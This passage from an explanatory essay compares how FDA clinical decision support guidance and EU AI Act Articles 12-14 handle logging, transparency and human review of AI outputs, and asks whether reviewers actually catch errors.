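US law gives software makers a reason to show their evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many programs that advise doctors. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some of these programs from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, sets out the four conditions. A program must meet all of them:

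1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
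4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations when deciding about a patient.

Software that fails a condition can still be legal, but it counts as a device and may need the FDA's clearance or approval. A program that reads mammograms or predicts a heart attack from a continuous heart trace fails the first condition, however well it explains its output. The exemption also doesn't cover advice aimed at patients.

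The guidance is not binding, and companies may satisfy the law in other ways. For the fourth condition, the FDA's guidance recommends that the software or its labelling describe four things in plain language:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs the program needs and how to obtain them
- how the developers built and tested the program, with what data and what results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

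The FDA also warns against overloading the reader and suggests first showing the information that matters most for the decision, with more detail available on request.

Suppose a program recommends a drug based on a treatment guideline. A doctor would need to see which guideline it used and which facts about the patient it matched to the guideline's criteria. The doctor could then notice that the program had used an old kidney test. A fluent explanation of why the drug is suitable would not be enough if it left out the date of the test.

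The recommendation about corrupted inputs would have only partly helped with the Allegheny fault. The faulty queries returned zeros, which are ordinary values for the number of earlier referrals, so the software would probably not have flagged them as missing or unexpected. To catch the error, a worker who saw "0 earlier referrals" would have had to compare it with the county's records.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also cites automation bias, which it says urgency makes worse. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance removed most of the earlier language that failed such software under the third condition, and added time pressure and the level of automation to the discussion of the fourth. The FDA is right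 to distinguish evidence that is on the screen from evidence that a professional has time to use, but a doctor with enough time may still not read it.

The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to draft guidance over the coming year.

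### Records, instructions and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead places duties on what it calls high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring and many AI-based medical devices. Three of the Act's articles directly concern review.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article doesn't list what each entry must contain, except for systems used for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Logs for these systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

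Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the logs. Most of this information is about the system in general, so an employer could learn that a hiring program is 90% accurate without learning which line of a CV led it to reject a particular applicant.

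Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except for some uses in policing, migration and border control.

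None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

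### Availability, reading and effect under these rules

The rules differ in how far they go beyond making evidence available.

| Rule | What must be available | Must someone review each output? | Must someone measure how many errors reviewers catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, fourth condition | The basis for a recommendation | No | No, though some developers may need usability tests |
| EU, Article 12 | Automatic logs | No | No |
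| EU, Article 13 | Instructions, including the system's accuracy | No | No |
| EU, Article 14 | Means to understand, override and stop the system | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Not explicitly |
| New York's model court rule | Nothing beyond the public legal record | Yes, and the signature certifies it | No |

Although Google's summaries link to their sources, Pew found that people opened a source link in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Doctors have stronger reasons to check than people searching the web, so they should open the evidence more often. But the FDA's condition depends on what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a program could meet it even if most doctors never opened the evidence.

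New York's rule requires people to read, and invented citations are the kind of error it should prevent most easily. *Withers* suggests that a written duty won't be enough for everyone, and even a careful lawyer who obeys it can miss a precedent that the filing leaves out. To find out whether the rule works, a court would have to compare filings from before and after it took effect, including those in which nobody has yet complained of an error.

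The logs described in Article 12 are closest to the records that Anthropic searched. They may be more useful for finding a pattern of failures later than for helping someone decide about one output, in which case it matters a great deal how long organisations keep them. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and was discovered in August, so a company that deleted comparable records after six months would have lost the evidence by then.

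Article 14 comes closest to requiring the conditions in Allegheny County, where workers could override the score, knew how to make the decision without it and had records they could use to challenge it. The word "effectively" in the article could also justify demanding proof that oversight works. But a provider might instead cite a warning about automation bias and a button for rejecting the output as evidence of compliance. Participants in several experiments could also reject the output, but still accepted most of the wrong answers.

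Having two people verify a biometric match, as the rule requires, should catch more errors than having one person do it, but both may well make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph.

Law has one established example of measured reliability. When lawyers use software to find relevant documents among those a party must hand over, they can label a sample by hand to estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. US courts have accepted this for more than a decade. *From Process to Evidence* attributes the success to three features of the task: the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard courts apply is itself a rate. A newly drafted brief has none of these features, but it is still possible to measure what share of errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in test briefs, and to count false alarms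 by including correct briefs.
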